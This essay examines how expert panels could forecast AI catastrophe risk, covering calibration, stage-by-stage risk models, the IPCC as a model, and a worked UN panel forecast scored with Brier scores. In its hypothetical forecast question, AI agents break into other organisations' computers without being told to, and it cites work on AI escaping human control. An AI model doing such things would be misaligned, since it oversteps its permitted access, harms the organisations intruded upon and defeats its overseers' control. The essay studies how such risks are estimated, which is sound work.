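Good calibration on near-term questions can show that a forecaster knows how sure to be when the answer depends on familiar processes. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true half the time deserves little trust when she says she is 99% sure a disaster won't happen. But when two well-calibrated forecasters disagree about the risk of a disaster, their near-term records cannot show who is right. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the scored questions overall, and their accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

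In a later project, the same institute brought together 11 people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at around 0.1% and 11 who put it at 20% or more. They spent weeks looking for questions about the next few years whose answers would change their minds. The participants estimated that the answer to even the best question would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups.

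Engineers who assess rare accidents usually break them into steps, and Jackson and colleagues examine whether this would work for AI. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Researchers can still test some of the steps, for example by giving novice hackers an AI model in a randomised trial and comparing their success with the level assumed in the risk model.

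An estimate for a whole attack can be badly calibrated even if the estimate for each stage is well calibrated. Suppose an attack has three stages, and for each stage there is a 10% chance that next year's AI will be able to guide a novice through it. The chance that AI will be able to guide a novice through all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, if the three chances are independent, but one in ten if a model that can handle one stage can always handle the others. Most current risk models assume independence, according to Jackson and colleagues, although AI abilities tend to improve together. With ten such probabilities, somebody would have to estimate how each of 45 pairs is related.

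Risk models also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so workshop participants suggested that many of the models work best as lower bounds on risk. That makes them poor evidence that a system is safe. They can still help a government choose between precautions, because two models whose damage estimates differ tenfold may still show that the same safeguard would reduce the damage most.

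The participants disagreed about who should supply the numbers. Few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. Superforecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody knows how well they would do on such technical questions. Some participants wanted to test AI models as substitutes for experts. This is cheap but circular, since the models would be estimating the danger from systems like themselves. Anthropic already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment in its risk report. That review may catch mistakes, but a panel should not count it as an independent opinion.

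Some participants liked the idea of an IPCC for AI, in which separate teams would build risk models and one body would compare them, but they had doubts about copying the IPCC. In Jackson and colleagues' account, the IPCC's search for consensus exposed it to governments that preferred low estimates, and its reports understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. AI developers also have strong commercial reasons to press for low estimates. The worry about pressure is better founded than the charge of understatement, which fits the IPCC's record on ice and sea level better than its record on temperature. The UN's AI panel avoids pressure from governments by not seeking their approval, though its own search for consensus could have the same effect.

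Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. A panel can at least check whether each member's estimates are consistent. Suppose a member puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 at 2%, and says she would raise it to 6% if AI agents broke into several outside organisations next year and lower it to 1% if they did not. These figures are consistent only if she thinks the break-ins have a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. If she has told the panel that their chance is 45%, her estimate for the catastrophe should be about 3.3%. The check can expose a mistake before any disaster happens, though it cannot show that 3.3% is right.

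### One question from first estimate to score

Suppose the UN panel decides to include forecasts in its next annual report. It asks whether developers or governments will confirm, between June 2027 and May 2028, at least three incidents in which an AI agent broke into another organisation's computers without being told to. Before anyone answers, the staff define what counts as a break-in and as confirmation, and name two outsiders to judge the result.

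Each of the 40 members then privately writes down a probability and her reasons. Ten say 10%, ten say 20%, ten say 40% and ten say 70%, for an average of 35%. The staff show everyone the spread without names and ask for the reasons behind the highest and lowest figures.

The members mostly agree about how AI agents will behave but disagree about whether companies will admit to incidents. Those who said 10% expected companies to stay silent, while those who said 70% were thinking of new reporting laws. A lawyer on the panel explains what the laws require, and the members privately answer again. This time ten say 20%, ten 40%, ten 50% and ten 70%, so the average rises to 45%.

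The panel publishes both averages and how many members gave each figure. Two members sign a statement that the number of reported incidents depends as much on companies' honesty as on the danger, so a low count should not reassure anyone. They also estimate how many incidents will go unreported. The other members reply in a paragraph beside the statement.

If a powerful new model comes out in October, the panel can poll its members again and publish the change, but it keeps the original forecast for scoring. The two judges announce the result twelve months after the start of the forecast period. If there were three or more incidents, the second average gets a Brier score of (0.45 − 1)², or 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the first, so the discussion improved the forecast. If there were fewer, the second average scores 0.20 and the first 0.12, so the discussion made the forecast worse.

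Most of these steps have support from other fields, but hardly any have been tried on an official AI panel:

| Step | Evidence from other fields | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Precise question | EFSA requires it, and vague wording made SAGE's forecasts hard to score | Changing the wording moved researchers' forecasts by decades |
| Private first estimates | FDA votes became less uniform when members stopped voting in turn | Forecasting tournaments use them, but nobody has compared them with open polling |
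| Discussion and second estimates | Second answers were more accurate in the IDEA studies | Discussion hardly moved estimates of extinction risk in 2022, and its effect on accuracy is unknown |
| Published spread | Readers understood the IPCC's terms better with numbers beside them | Untested |
| Signed dissent | Drug and nuclear safety committees use it, but nobody has measured its effect on calibration | Untested |
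| Scoring after a year | Weather forecasters get constant feedback and are well calibrated | Researchers have scored tournaments, but no official panel has a published score |

The outcome of one forecast is almost no evidence of whether a panel is well calibrated. With 20 questions a year, the UN panel would have 60 outcomes by the end of a three-year term, slightly more than it takes to tell a forecaster whose predictions come true 60% of the time from one whose predictions come true 80% of the time. That assumes the outcomes are independent, but a single leap in AI's abilities could decide a dozen of them at once, so the staff should spread the questions over subjects such as jobs, cybersecurity and medicine.

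At the pace that Hemming and colleagues report, members would need only about a day to answer all 20 questions at a meeting like the one in Madrid. Staff would need several weeks beforehand to write good questions. The panel could put a question about catastrophic harm through the same two rounds and publish the spread of answers, as long as it kept that question out of the score and told readers why.
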